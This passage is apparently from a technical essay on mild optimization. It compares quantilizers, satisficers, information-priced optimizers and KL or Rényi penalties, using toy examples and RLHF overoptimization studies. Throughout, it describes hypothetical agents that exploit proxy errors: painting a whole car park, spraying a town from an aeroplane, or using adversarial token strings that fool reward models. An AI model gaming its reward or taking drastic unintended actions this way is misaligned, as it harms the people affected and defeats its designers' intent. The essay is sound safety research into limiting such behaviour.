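The argument is that a quantilizer and an optimizer with limited output can each do as well as the other, give or take a few bits. Suppose the optimizer can send only n bits, so it has 2ⁿ possible messages, each describing a strategy. If the default picks messages at random, the best one has a default probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ picks that message or one that scores equally well. Conversely, the optimizer can use a fixed pseudo-random generator to list strategies sampled from the quantilizer's default. If the list is a few times 2ⁿ strategies long, at least one is almost certain to be in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and the optimizer can send its position in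 about n bits. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with the idea.

But two agents can perform almost equally well even though one is far more likely to do something extreme. Suppose one of the optimizer's 1,024 messages describes an extreme plan with a proxy utility of 0.9999, which a person would follow one time in a billion. Suppose also that at least one in 1,024 of people's ordinary actions scores 0.999. The optimizer sends the extreme message every time. A quantilizer with q = 1/1024 and a default taken from human behaviour follows that plan about one time in a million. Their proxy scores differ by less than 0.001, but the optimizer's expected hidden cost from the extreme plan is about a million times as large.

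A plan can be short to describe even if hardly anyone would do it. A limit on output gives the same cap as a quantilizer only if the default consists of random messages, which a designer has no reason to trust.

By contrast, an agent that limits its search to N fresh draws from the default and takes the best one can choose option x only if x is among the draws. The chance of that is at most N × p₀(x), the same cap that a quantilizer has with q = 1/N. The search-limited agent is much easier to build, because it doesn't have to rank every option beforehand.

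### Finding a default one can trust

The guarantee is relative to the default, so it is only as good as the default. If one act in a thousand under the default is catastrophic and also scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may choose it every time. A uniform default would be a poor choice, because a person would not do most of the things an AI system could do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform default among the decision rules it analyses.

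If the default is human behaviour, a quantilizer will hardly ever do things that people hardly ever do, which protects against bizarre strategies. MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by causing some other fatal disease. The same protection applies to building a maximiser to do the job, which is a good way to satisfice.

A designer could train a model to predict what people do and use its predictions as the default. But a very good predictor might be nearly certain of a person's next action, which would leave the quantilizer little to choose from. The designer might fix this by slightly varying the circumstances, such as the order in which the person sees the options or the temperature of the room, and using the spread of predicted choices. This seems harmless for most decisions, but changing the temperature would be a bad idea if it affects which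 choice is best, as when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers taking the default from a generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing. Jermyn sees little advantage in a quantilizer over using the model directly, since it is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful, and it also takes a lot of computation. The objection is fair if the model can already do the task. If it can't, the alternative may be a maximiser, and a quantilizer could be much safer.

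The result also depends on what counts as an option, as it did with the two buses that differed only in colour. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and a great many others lead to a faulty state with a slightly higher displayed reward. An agent that chooses at random between the two states ends up in the good one half the time, but a quantilizer with a uniform default over actions would nearly always end up in the faulty one, because so many actions lead there.

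### Many decisions in a row

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the cap limits how much an action's probability can increase at each decision, and these increases multiply over a sequence of decisions. Suppose that at each of ten steps the action with the highest proxy score has a default probability of one in ten. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes that action every time, so it is certain to produce a sequence that has a one in ten billion chance under the default.

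Capping each decision separately works if the hidden harm from each doesn't depend on the others. The harm from each decision is then, on average, at most ten times the default's, and so is the total. But some harms arise only from several decisions combined. An agent might buy all the pink paint in the country through a series of ordinary orders, and a cap on each order would do little to prevent it.

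Alternatively, the agent can quantilize once, over complete plans. The cap then covers the whole sequence, but it leaves much less room for improvement. If a ten-step plan can become at most ten times as likely as under the default, each step can become only about 1.26 times as likely on average.

Choosing among complete plans also makes it harder to decide what counts as an option. Everitt and colleagues point out that many different plans may collect their reward from the same faulty state, so choosing randomly among the best plans would not avoid that state. They define an agent that favours plans whose reward comes from many different states, but they consider it impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

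## Where the cost-sensitive optimizer and the satisficer part

In the ticket model, an optimizer that is charged 0.02 per draw behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8. To tell them apart, we have to change the problem and see which agent's behaviour changes.

Suppose plans are worth anything from 0 to M, where M was previously 1. The reasoning that gave the threshold of 0.8 now gives

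t = M − √(2cM)

and the optimizer makes M/√(2cM) draws on average. The satisficer accepts at 0.8 whatever happens. In the table, net value is the average value of the accepted plan minus 0.02 (or the new charge) for each draw.

| What changes | Optimizer accepts at | Optimizer's draws | Optimizer's net value | Satisficer's draws | Satisficer's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 |
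| Plans worth 0 to 10 | 9.37 | 16 | 9.37 | 1.1 | 5.38 |
| Plans worth 1 to 2 | 1.80 | 5 | 1.80 | 1 | 1.48 |
| Charge falls to 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Charge rises to 0.1 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Plans worth 0 to 0.5 | 0.36 | 3.5 | 0.36 | Never stops | Falls without limit |
| Plans worth 0 to 0.03 | Makes no draws | 0 | 0 | Never stops | Falls without limit |

When plans are worth up to 10, the optimizer becomes much more selective, because a better plan can now add far more value while the charge per draw stays the same. It ends up with a random plan from the best 6%, so it can be 16 times as likely to choose a particular plan as an agent picking at random, compared with 1.1 times for the satisficer. If the plans really are that valuable, the satisficer gives up about four units of value on every task. But if the high values come from an error in the proxy, the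 optimizer is searching harder for plans that exploit the error. The agent has only the proxy to go by, so it can't tell these cases apart.

Adding 1 to the value of every plan doesn't change how long the optimizer searches, since its search depends only on the differences between plans, but it makes the satisficer accept the first plan it sees. Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing*, shows that the optimizer's threshold rises one for one with the average value of the options and also rises with their spread. For example, plans worth between 0.25 and 0.75 have the same average as plans worth between 0 and 1, but the threshold is 0.61 instead of 0.80. So a more inventive optimizer, whose plans vary more, will have a higher threshold even if its average plan is no better.

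Lowering the charge for deliberation has a similar effect. The number of draws is inversely proportional to the square root of the charge, so a charge a hundred times lower leads to ten times as many draws. In the search model of Caplin and colleagues, attempts to evaluate a plan can also fail. If the agent is charged c per attempt and each attempt succeeds with probability q, it behaves as though the charge were c/q per evaluation. An agent that gets better at evaluating plans therefore becomes less mild, even if the charge per attempt stays the same.

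The satisficer does worst when no plan reaches its level. If no plan is worth more than 0.5, the satisficer searches forever, while the optimizer accepts a plan worth more than 0.36. If no plan is worth more than 0.03, the first draw isn't worth the 0.02 charge, so the optimizer gives up without searching.

Suppose there are only a thousand plans, none worth more than 0.5, and the satisficer's level is above that. If the satisficer takes the best plan when none reaches its level, it will examine all thousand and pick the best, as a maximiser would if it were not charged for thinking. The cost-sensitive optimizer stops after three or four draws, with a plan from roughly the best 28%. Setting the level too high therefore removes all the mildness the designer wanted from the satisficer, so the charge works better in this case.

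Simon's answer was to let the level fall. Suppose the satisficer starts at 0.8, accepts or refuses each plan as it comes, and lowers its level by 0.05 after each refusal. When plans are worth up to 0.5, it does stop, after about 11 draws, but its net value is only 0.20, compared with the optimizer's 0.36. When plans are worth up to 10, it still accepts almost any plan.

People respond to some of these changes. In experiments by Caplin and colleagues, students with no time limit missed the best option 33.7% of the time, averaged over the six types of task. A two-minute limit raised this to 39.5%, and it rose to 43.6% when later searching was also less likely to affect their payment. Like an optimizer, the students searched less well when searching was worth less, but they did not lower their levels as the two minutes passed.

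### The exchange rate that utility theory leaves open

Making plans worth ten times as much has the same effect on the optimizer as making draws ten times cheaper. With plans worth 0 to 1 and a charge of 0.002, the threshold is 0.937 and the agent again makes 16 draws. Matějka and McKay point out that the same is true of a charge for information. If I is the information the agent buys, then

10 × E[U] − λI = 10 × (E[U] − (λ/10) × I)

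and the 10 outside the brackets doesn't affect which choice is best. Multiplying every utility by ten is the same as cutting λ to a tenth.

A charged agent's behaviour depends on the scale of its utility function, which is awkward because expected utility theory doesn't fix that scale. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents between gambles unchanged, so a designer who writes that a pink car is worth 10 has expressed the same preferences as one who writes that it is worth 1. An ordinary maximiser would treat the two functions alike. But in the guessing game at λ = 0.5, a charged agent that earns 1 for a correct guess is right 88% of the time, while one that earns 10 is wrong about twice in a billion guesses.

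Departures from a default also depend on the scale of the utilities. At λ = 0.5, the car painter took the extreme plan, with its guards and spare car, about 1.02 times for every thousand ordinary jobs. Multiplying the utilities by 100 raises this to about 7 for every thousand. Multiplying them by 1,000 makes the extreme plan roughly 400,000 times as likely as the ordinary one.

A price of 0.5 per nat means nothing until the designer has also chosen a scale for utility. A satisficer's aspiration level is a number on that scale too, but the designer can describe it as an outcome, such as a car with two even coats of paint, and convert it if the scale changes. The price could be set in a similar way if the designer knew how much chance of success they would give up to save one nat. Someone who pays for the computation might know this, but a designer who adds the charge only to make the agent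 mild doesn't care about nats, and so can choose the price only by looking at the behaviour it produces.

An agent's behaviour reveals only the ratio of utility to price, so an observer could not tell an agent with small utilities and a low price from one with large utilities and a high price in the same ratio. Ortega and Braun use this when they extend their theory to sequences of decisions. They give each step its own price and adjust the utilities so that the agent's choices stay the same.

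The designer could instead make the charge for each draw proportional to the value of the best possible plan. If the charge is 2% of that value, the threshold is always 80% of it and the agent always makes five draws. The agent then picks from the best fifth of plans whatever the scale, as a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would. To set this charge, the designer must know the highest score that any plan can get. If the proxy wildly overrates one unusual plan, the charge becomes so large that differences among ordinary plans no longer justify a second draw.

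The problem is worse for an agent with several jobs. If the same charge for information and deliberation applies to every job, the agent optimizes hardest where its utilities are largest, so it might optimize mildly when painting cars but come close to maximizing when running a hospital. That may be a sensible way to divide its attention, but an error in the proxy would also do the most damage at the hospital.

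### One large stake is enough

A single high-stakes option can also change how the agent treats its other options. Matějka and McKay prove this with an example of two states and three actions. The numbers below fit their example, with λ = 0.5 and a 75% chance of state 1.

| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High-stakes | 10 | −10 |

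If only the risky and safe actions are available, the agent acquires no information and always takes the safe one. Adding the high-stakes action gives it a strong reason to find out which state it is in. It then acquires 0.81 bits, which is all there is to know about the state, and almost never makes a mistake. It takes the high-stakes action in state 1 and the risky one in state 2, and no longer takes the safe action.

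A satisficer that accepts anything it knows to be worth 0.5 would take the safe action both times. It would also miss out on an average payoff of 7.75, which is a large loss if the payoffs are right. A designer who tested the cost-sensitive optimizer on only the first two actions would have seen it gather no information and play safe, but would not have learned how it behaves once the third appears.

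### An extreme act that needs no information

A charge on mutual information is zero for an agent that does the same thing in every state, so it won't deter an agent that starts out believing in a drastic plan. Raising the charge can even drive an agent towards such a plan.

Suppose a customer's car is one of a thousand identical cars in a car park, and the agent doesn't know which. The proxy utility is 1 if the customer's car ends up pink. The designers included a penalty for wasted paint, but set it so low that painting all thousand cars lowers the score by only 0.2. The agent can either find out which car is the customer's, which takes up to ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information, or paint every car and score 0.8 without finding out anything.

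The net value of looking for the right car is

λ ln((exp(1/λ) + 999)/1000)

which is the formula from the guessing game with a thousand states in place of two. At λ = 0.01 this comes to 0.93, so the agent looks up the car and paints it. At λ = 0.1 it comes to 0.31, so the agent paints all thousand. The switch happens at a price of about 0.029. A designer who raised the price from 0.01 to 0.1 in the hope of making the agent milder would get 999 extra pink cars.

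The general reason is that information lets an agent act precisely. Without it, the agent has to choose an act that works in every state, and such acts are often large. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) describes an uninformed action as one that needs no information but performs badly. That is true of painting one car at random, but the charge doesn't guarantee that in general, and here the uninformed act performs well according to the proxy.

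A satisficer with a level of 0.8 isn't safe here either, because both plans meet that level. It paints whatever the first acceptable plan on its list specifies.

### Fixing the level and minimising the information

One could try to combine the two approaches by fixing a level of performance and having the agent reach it with as little information as possible. The agent would have no reason to exceed that level, and the designer would not need to set a penalty for using information. Machine-learning researchers have developed a version of this idea, though they aim for faster learning rather than safety.

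*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) studies agents that learn by trying actions with unknown rewards. In its opening example, each of K actions has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and trying an action reveals its reward. No method can have more than a t/K chance of trying the best action within t attempts, so searching for the best action is impractical when there are a million. But an agent that settles for the first reward above 1 − ε needs only about 1/ε attempts, however many actions there are. This example has the same structure as the ticket model, except that each attempt takes time instead of incurring a fee.

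Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best, does badly here. There is almost always a better action it hasn't tried, so it keeps trying new ones. Russo and Van Roy measure the total shortfall from the best reward, with later steps counting less. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before and there are very many actions, the shortfall is 50 for Thompson sampling and at most 10 for the satisficing version.

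Settling for a good enough action also reduces how much the agent has to learn. Identifying the best of a million actions takes 20 bits. By Russo and Van Roy's formula, identifying the first action within 0.2 of the best takes 3.6 bits, even if there are infinitely many actions.

They then ask how little information would be enough. Let θ stand for everything the agent doesn't know about its environment. The rate-distortion function is

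R(D) = the smallest I(A; θ) for which the average shortfall from the best action is at most D

where I(A; θ) is the mutual information between the action and the environment. The name comes from data compression, where the function gives the fewest bits that can describe something to within a given error. In the guessing game, a shortfall of 0 requires 1 bit, a shortfall of 0.12 requires 0.47 bits, and a shortfall of 0.5 requires none, since blind guessing is right half the time.

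An agent charged 0.5 per nat also acquires 0.47 bits and falls short by 0.12, so in a single fixed problem the hybrid behaves like a cost-sensitive optimizer. They behave differently when the charge changes. Halving it moves the optimizer from 0.47 to 0.87 bits, while the hybrid stays at 0.47 because its choice doesn't depend on the charge.

Its response to higher stakes depends on how the designer states the level. If a correct guess now earns 10 and the agent has to average 0.88, it can average 5 by guessing blindly, so it buys no information, much as the satisficer accepted almost any plan. Russo and Van Roy state the level as a shortfall from the best, which makes the agent buy more when the stakes rise. To stay within 0.12 of the best when a correct guess earns 10, it has to be right 98.8% of the time and buy 0.91 bits. Similarly, an agent that draws tickets worth up to 10 and has to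 come within 0.2 of the best accepts at 9.8. It makes 50 draws on average, three times as many as the cost-sensitive optimizer. A designer who wants the level to stay the same when the options improve must therefore state it as an absolute amount.

Later work moved back towards a price. Arumugam and Van Roy argue that a designer can't set a good target by hand without knowing a lot about the problem. They have the agent compute its own target at each step and update it as it learns, by minimising

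information + β × (average squared shortfall)

where β is a number that the designer picks. The agent finds the minimum by alternating between two calculations: how often it would take each action overall, and how likely each action should be in each possible environment. The second uses the formula of Matějka and McKay, with the squared shortfall in place of utility and β in place of 1/λ. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) compares such computed targets with the rule of taking the first action within ε of the best, on problems with 50 actions. The computed targets gave substantially better performance for the same amount of information. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) likewise prefers them to a target with a fixed ε, because they need fewer bits while still limiting the average shortfall.

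This brings back the exchange-rate problem in a stronger form for a designer who wants mildness. Because the shortfall is squared, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by a hundred.

### Maximising thrift

The hybrid no longer maximises its performance, but it is still a maximiser because it uses as little information as it can. Armstrong's commenter found the same problem with a satisficer that minimises effort and side effects.

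The car park shows how this can go wrong. If the hybrid has to reach a proxy score of 0.8, it paints all thousand cars every time, because that reaches 0.8 without any information. The cost-sensitive optimizer would look up the right car if the charge for information were low enough. If the hybrid's level is raised to 0.9, it still paints every car half the time, because the way to average 0.9 at the lowest charge is to toss a coin, look up the right car on heads and paint the whole car park on tails.

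An agent can also use little information and still use a lot of effort. Russo and Van Roy note that in data compression every bit takes the same resources to send, whereas an agent that learns by trying things may lose much more reward to get one bit than another. And to compute its target, Arumugam and Van Roy's agent has to work out how far each action falls short of the best one in every environment it considers possible. It limits how much it learns about the world, but it may do a great deal of computation to decide what to learn.

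The objective has two advantages over pursuing a goal without limit. Information can't fall below zero, so an agent that reaches zero can't reduce it further. The level also keeps the agent from giving up, which *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes as the best plan when the charge for computation is too high.

A designer could keep the fixed level but have the agent minimise its departure from a fixed default rather than minimise its information. In the car park, suppose the default gives painting every car a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally among the thousand single cars. An agent that must average a utility of 0.99 then looks up the customer's car and paints the right one about 99% of the time. It paints the whole car park in about one job in ten thousand. If the designer multiplied all the utilities by ten and raised the level to 9.9, the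 agent would behave the same way, because the level determines how strongly it departs from the default.

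## Rare disasters: what a price permits and a cap forbids

In the car park, the proxy scored the drastic act slightly below the intended one. Proxies can make much larger errors, and the worst may be on acts so unusual that no designer thought to test them. Suppose one way to make a car pink is to spray the whole town from an aeroplane. A painter would do this once in a billion jobs, so its default probability ε is 10⁻⁹. The proxy scores of ordinary plans are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but the proxy mistakenly gives the aeroplane a score V above 1. How large must V be before the agent uses the aeroplane more than half the time?

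For an agent that pays λ per nat of departure from the default, the odds of the aeroplane against all the ordinary plans together are

ε exp(V/λ) / E exp(U/λ)

where E is the average over ordinary plans under the default. Setting these odds to 1 and taking logarithms gives the tipping point:

V = λ [ln(1/ε) + ln E exp(U/λ)]

At λ = 0.1, the average of exp(U/λ) is 0.1 × (exp(10) − 1), or about 2,203, and its natural logarithm is about 7.7. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7. The tipping point is therefore 0.1 × (7.7 + 20.7), or about 2.8.

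So the tipping point comes when the proxy scores the aeroplane at a little under three times the best ordinary plan. The change is abrupt, with the agent using the aeroplane about once in 4,500 jobs at V = 2 and in 83% of jobs at V = 3. Rarity offers little protection, since making the aeroplane a thousand times rarer would raise the tipping point by only 0.69.

An agent that pays for each draw is much harder to tempt. At c = 0.005 the ticket agent stops at the first plan above 0.9. Once it has an ordinary plan worth nearly 1, the aeroplane makes another draw worth about ε × (V − 1), which exceeds the charge only if

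V > 1 + c/ε

or about five million. Below this point, the agent hardly ever finds the aeroplane. Even at V = 2.5 million it uses it less than twice in a hundred million jobs. Above five million it refuses every ordinary plan and keeps drawing until the aeroplane turns up, which takes a billion draws on average. This assumes that the agent knows the aeroplane is among the possible draws. The protection also shrinks in proportion to the charge, so if draws became a million times cheaper, a score of about 6 would be enough.

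A quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses the aeroplane at most ε/q of the time, or once in a hundred million jobs, whether the score V is 2 or 2 trillion. The same is true of a satisficer that draws plans from the default and takes the first one that scores above 0.9.

| Agent | Chance of the aeroplane at V = 2 | Score at which it probably uses the aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.1 per nat | 1 in 4,500 | 2.8 |
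| Pays 0.005 per draw | 1 in 100 million | 5 million |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | None |
| Satisficer with a level of 0.9 | 1 in 100 million | None |

The agent charged per nat also does worse on ordinary jobs, where its ordinary plans score 0.90 on average, against 0.95 for the quantilizer. To raise that average to 0.95, the designer would have to cut λ to 0.05, which would lower the tipping point to 1.9.

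A cap protects the town because it applies however highly an act scores on the proxy, but it applies even when the proxy is right. If an unusual plan really were worth a thousand times as much as any other, the quantilizer would still pass it over almost every time. That loses little in painting cars, but it could lose a lot in medical research, where the designer may be hoping for an idea that hardly anyone would have.

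### When a search with a threshold is a quantilizer

The ticket agent and the quantilizer have the same chance of using the aeroplane at V = 2 because they are following the same rule. Suppose an agent draws plans from the default p₀ until it finds an acceptable one, and a fraction a of the default is acceptable. The chance that it rejects exactly k plans and then draws a particular acceptable plan x is (1 − a)ᵏ p₀(x). Adding this up over every possible k gives

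p(x) = p₀(x)/a

which is a quantilizer's probability with q = a. The ticket agent accepts anything above 1 − √(2c), and ticket values are equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1, so it behaves as a quantilizer with

q = √(2c)

This equals 0.1 when c = 0.005. A maximiser charged for its thinking can therefore have the cap that others say it lacks.

The cap holds only while the agent draws blindly from a default that the designer trusts. A capable agent would probably learn which kinds of plan score well and propose more of them. Suppose it proposes the aeroplane once in a hundred draws. The satisficer with a level of 0.9 then uses the aeroplane in about 9% of jobs. The agent charged 0.005 per draw loses more protection, because its tipping point falls from five million to 1 + 0.005/0.01, or 1.5. All the protection came from how rarely the aeroplane turned up, so it weakened even though the level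 and the charge stayed the same. A designer who relies on this kind of search therefore has to control how the agent generates its plans.

### A budget of nats is not a cap on each act

Some designers fix the number of nats an agent may use instead of setting a price. This sounds like a hard limit, but what it limits is an average. With a budget of 5 nats, the highest probability p that the agent can give the aeroplane satisfies

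p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) = 5

and the solution is about 0.27. A quantilizer with q = e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, also departs from the default by 5 nats. It uses the aeroplane at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the time, which is nearly two million times less often.

An agent with an information budget can use its nats unevenly. Using the aeroplane takes about 19 nats each time, but an agent that does so 27% of the time can follow the default on the other occasions using almost none. A quantilizer can't offset an extreme act with ordinary ones in this way, because its cap applies to every act separately. Tightening the budget helps less than one might expect, since a single nat still allows the aeroplane about 6% of the time.

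The amount of budget used also doesn't depend on how extreme the score is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, imagine an AI that can adjust the true quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the proxy, and how severely. More severe exploits raise the proxy score without using more of the budget. They think it likely that such an agent would let the quality of its answers fall to nothing, because once the exploits score highly enough, giving up quality lowers the score least.

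### Whether proxies make errors that large

The tipping point grows in proportion to ln(1/ε), so a price per nat works as long as the proxy's largest errors don't grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity. Kwa and colleagues prove a related theorem about heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the proxy's scores under the default are heavy-tailed, an agent can reach an arbitrarily high average score while departing from the default by arbitrarily few nats.

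Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so the chance of a score above a million is one in a trillion. If the agent raises that chance to one in ten thousand, its average proxy score is at least 100, yet it departs from the original distribution by less than 0.002 nats. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would take about 100 nats. With the 1/t² distribution, no positive price per nat is high enough to deter every change of this kind.

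Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", but their theorem shows only that true utility ends up no higher than under the default, because all the optimization raises the error rather than true utility. Whether the outcome is worse than the default depends on whether the acts with huge scores are also harmful, as in the aeroplane example.

They also prove a favorable result for the price. If the proxy is the sum of true utility and an independent error, both are light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then lowering the price raises true utility without limit. For example, if both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under the default, then at λ = 0.5 the agent's average proxy score rises by 4, and half of that increase is in true utility. In this case a KL penalty works as its users hope, and a designer would gain little by insisting on a cap.

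The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the error is independent of the true utility. Kwa and colleagues accept that this assumption probably fails in practice, and they found that the obvious ways of weakening it are not enough. An act often gets an inflated score by sacrificing something the designer wanted, so the error rises as the true utility falls.

A threshold does not restore the lost usefulness. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among all acts scoring above some level, which they suggest as a model of a satisficer. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, then as the level rises, almost every act that passes does so because of error, and true utility falls back to the default's average. So a quantilizer with a tiny q may also do no better than the default, though its bound on harm holds however the errors are distributed.

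A simpler repair is to limit the scores. If no act can get a proxy score above 1, an agent charged 0.1 per nat uses the aeroplane once in a hundred million jobs, exactly as often as the quantilizer with q = 0.1. In general, with scores between 0 and 1, a price of λ makes no act more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as under the default. A price and a limit on scores together therefore act as a cap, though it may be a loose one. At λ = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000 times the default probability. The limit has to apply to each act's score. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting only the average score has the opposite effect, because the agent soon reaches the maximum reward and then does best by returning to the default.

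*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect badly overrated acts. It studies agents scored only on outcomes, such as a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and passed tests. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because an agent has to be competent to cause that much harm. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. These results favour staying close to a harmless default, but they don't show whether the limit should be a price or a cap.

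### What KL penalties did in language models

Most of the evidence on these penalties comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model, which is the proxy, to predict which of two replies people will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on it, usually subtracting a KL penalty for departing from the model they started with, which serves as the default. All the published algorithms Carey found in 2019 that combine imitation with optimization also used a weighted sum of this kind.

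Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves away from its default. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train and test proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which the model writes n replies and the proxy picks one.

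In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the default, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. These curves imply that the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

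Gao and colleagues found that the popular KL penalty worked much like ending the training early. A higher penalty made the model settle sooner, but the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. At a given distance, a higher penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments. Stopping early still helps if it happens near the peak gold score, but the experiments gave no sign that the penalty steered the model towards better replies.

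The best-of-n results also show a weakness of caps. Taking the best of n replies caps each reply's probability at n times its default, yet the gold score still fell when n was large. Like a quantilizer's cap, this one gives little protection against errors that are common under the default.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would wrongly score highly. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and the chat model would almost never have written it. Using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the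 average reward by only about 0.02, so an agent charged for each nat would have no reason to do it.

These measurements suggest that the reward models of the time fell within the theorem's safe case. They are weak evidence about an act like the aeroplane, because 16,000 samples will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-billion event, and the search covered short strings of text rather than plans that an agent carries out in the world.

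### How far a KL budget should stretch

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the budget should be for a given amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of replies. They prove that a budget of K nats can raise the average true reward by at most

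σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, extra nats gain nothing, because the data don't contain enough information to use them well. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so a hundred times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more nats.

The experiments on the effect of data used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score under best-of-n closely followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992), but ln M itself fitted almost as well (0.990). Choosing replies by the KL-penalty formula gave much the same results.

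This is practical support for limiting KL divergence, and it shows that a designer can tie the limit to something measurable. But the theory assumes the light tails that make a budget safe. Under its bound, 5 nats can raise the average reward by at most 3.2 standard deviations, yet 5 nats can also give the aeroplane a probability of 0.27, however high the proxy scores it. The tests used 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts, about a million in all, so they would probably have missed a one-in-a-billion reply.

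### Penalties between a price and a cap

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, the generalization that Csaba used for information costs. For orders α above 1 it is

(1/(α − 1)) ln Σ p₀(x) (p(x)/p₀(x))^α

Raising the ratio to a power makes large departures count for more. As α grows without limit, the formula becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity that a quantilizer limits. The order thus sets how closely the penalty resembles a cap. With a budget of 5 nats, the aeroplane's highest possible probability falls quickly as the order rises:

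| Order α | Highest probability of the aeroplane |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.00038 |
| 4 | 0.0000076 |
| 10 | 0.0000007 |
| No limit (a cap on every act) | 0.00000015 |

The best policy under a Rényi budget also looks more like a quantilizer. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the top-scoring options, the policy has a threshold t, drops everything below it, and gives the rest probabilities proportional to

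p₀(x) (U(x) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

At order 2, doubling an option's distance above the threshold doubles its probability relative to the default. With a KL price of 0.1, every additional 0.23 of score multiplies the odds by ten. As the order grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero, so the boosts to all options above the threshold approach the same size, as with a quantilizer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget keeps the average proxy score finite for a wide class of heavy tails that excludes power laws like 1/t². They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a proxy whose scores they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to the power of 6, 8 or 10. A stronger reward model supplied the gold scores. The gold score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but it levelled off after rising when they used Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10.

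In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues did not build in the heavy tails. They trained a model to find strings of tokens that fool an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a type of attack that can earn high scores for nonsense. Another reward model judged the decoded text, and its scores rose and then fell under the KL penalty but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. This is the most direct evidence that the kind of penalty matters. Some of the effect may come from the penalty's strength, though, because the coefficient was the same at every order and the Rényi divergence never gets smaller as the order rises. The higher orders therefore penalized the same departure at least as heavily.

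A suitable price can even reproduce the cap exactly. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) let the agent make any reply up to M times as likely as it is under the default without charge, and charge it for any probability beyond that. If the charge per unit of probability is at least as high as the highest possible score, the best policy is to pick at random from the top 1/M of the default's replies. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they don't use that name. Sampling N replies and choosing at random from the best N/M approximates this policy. Unlike best-of-N, this method doesn't exploit the proxy's errors more as N grows.

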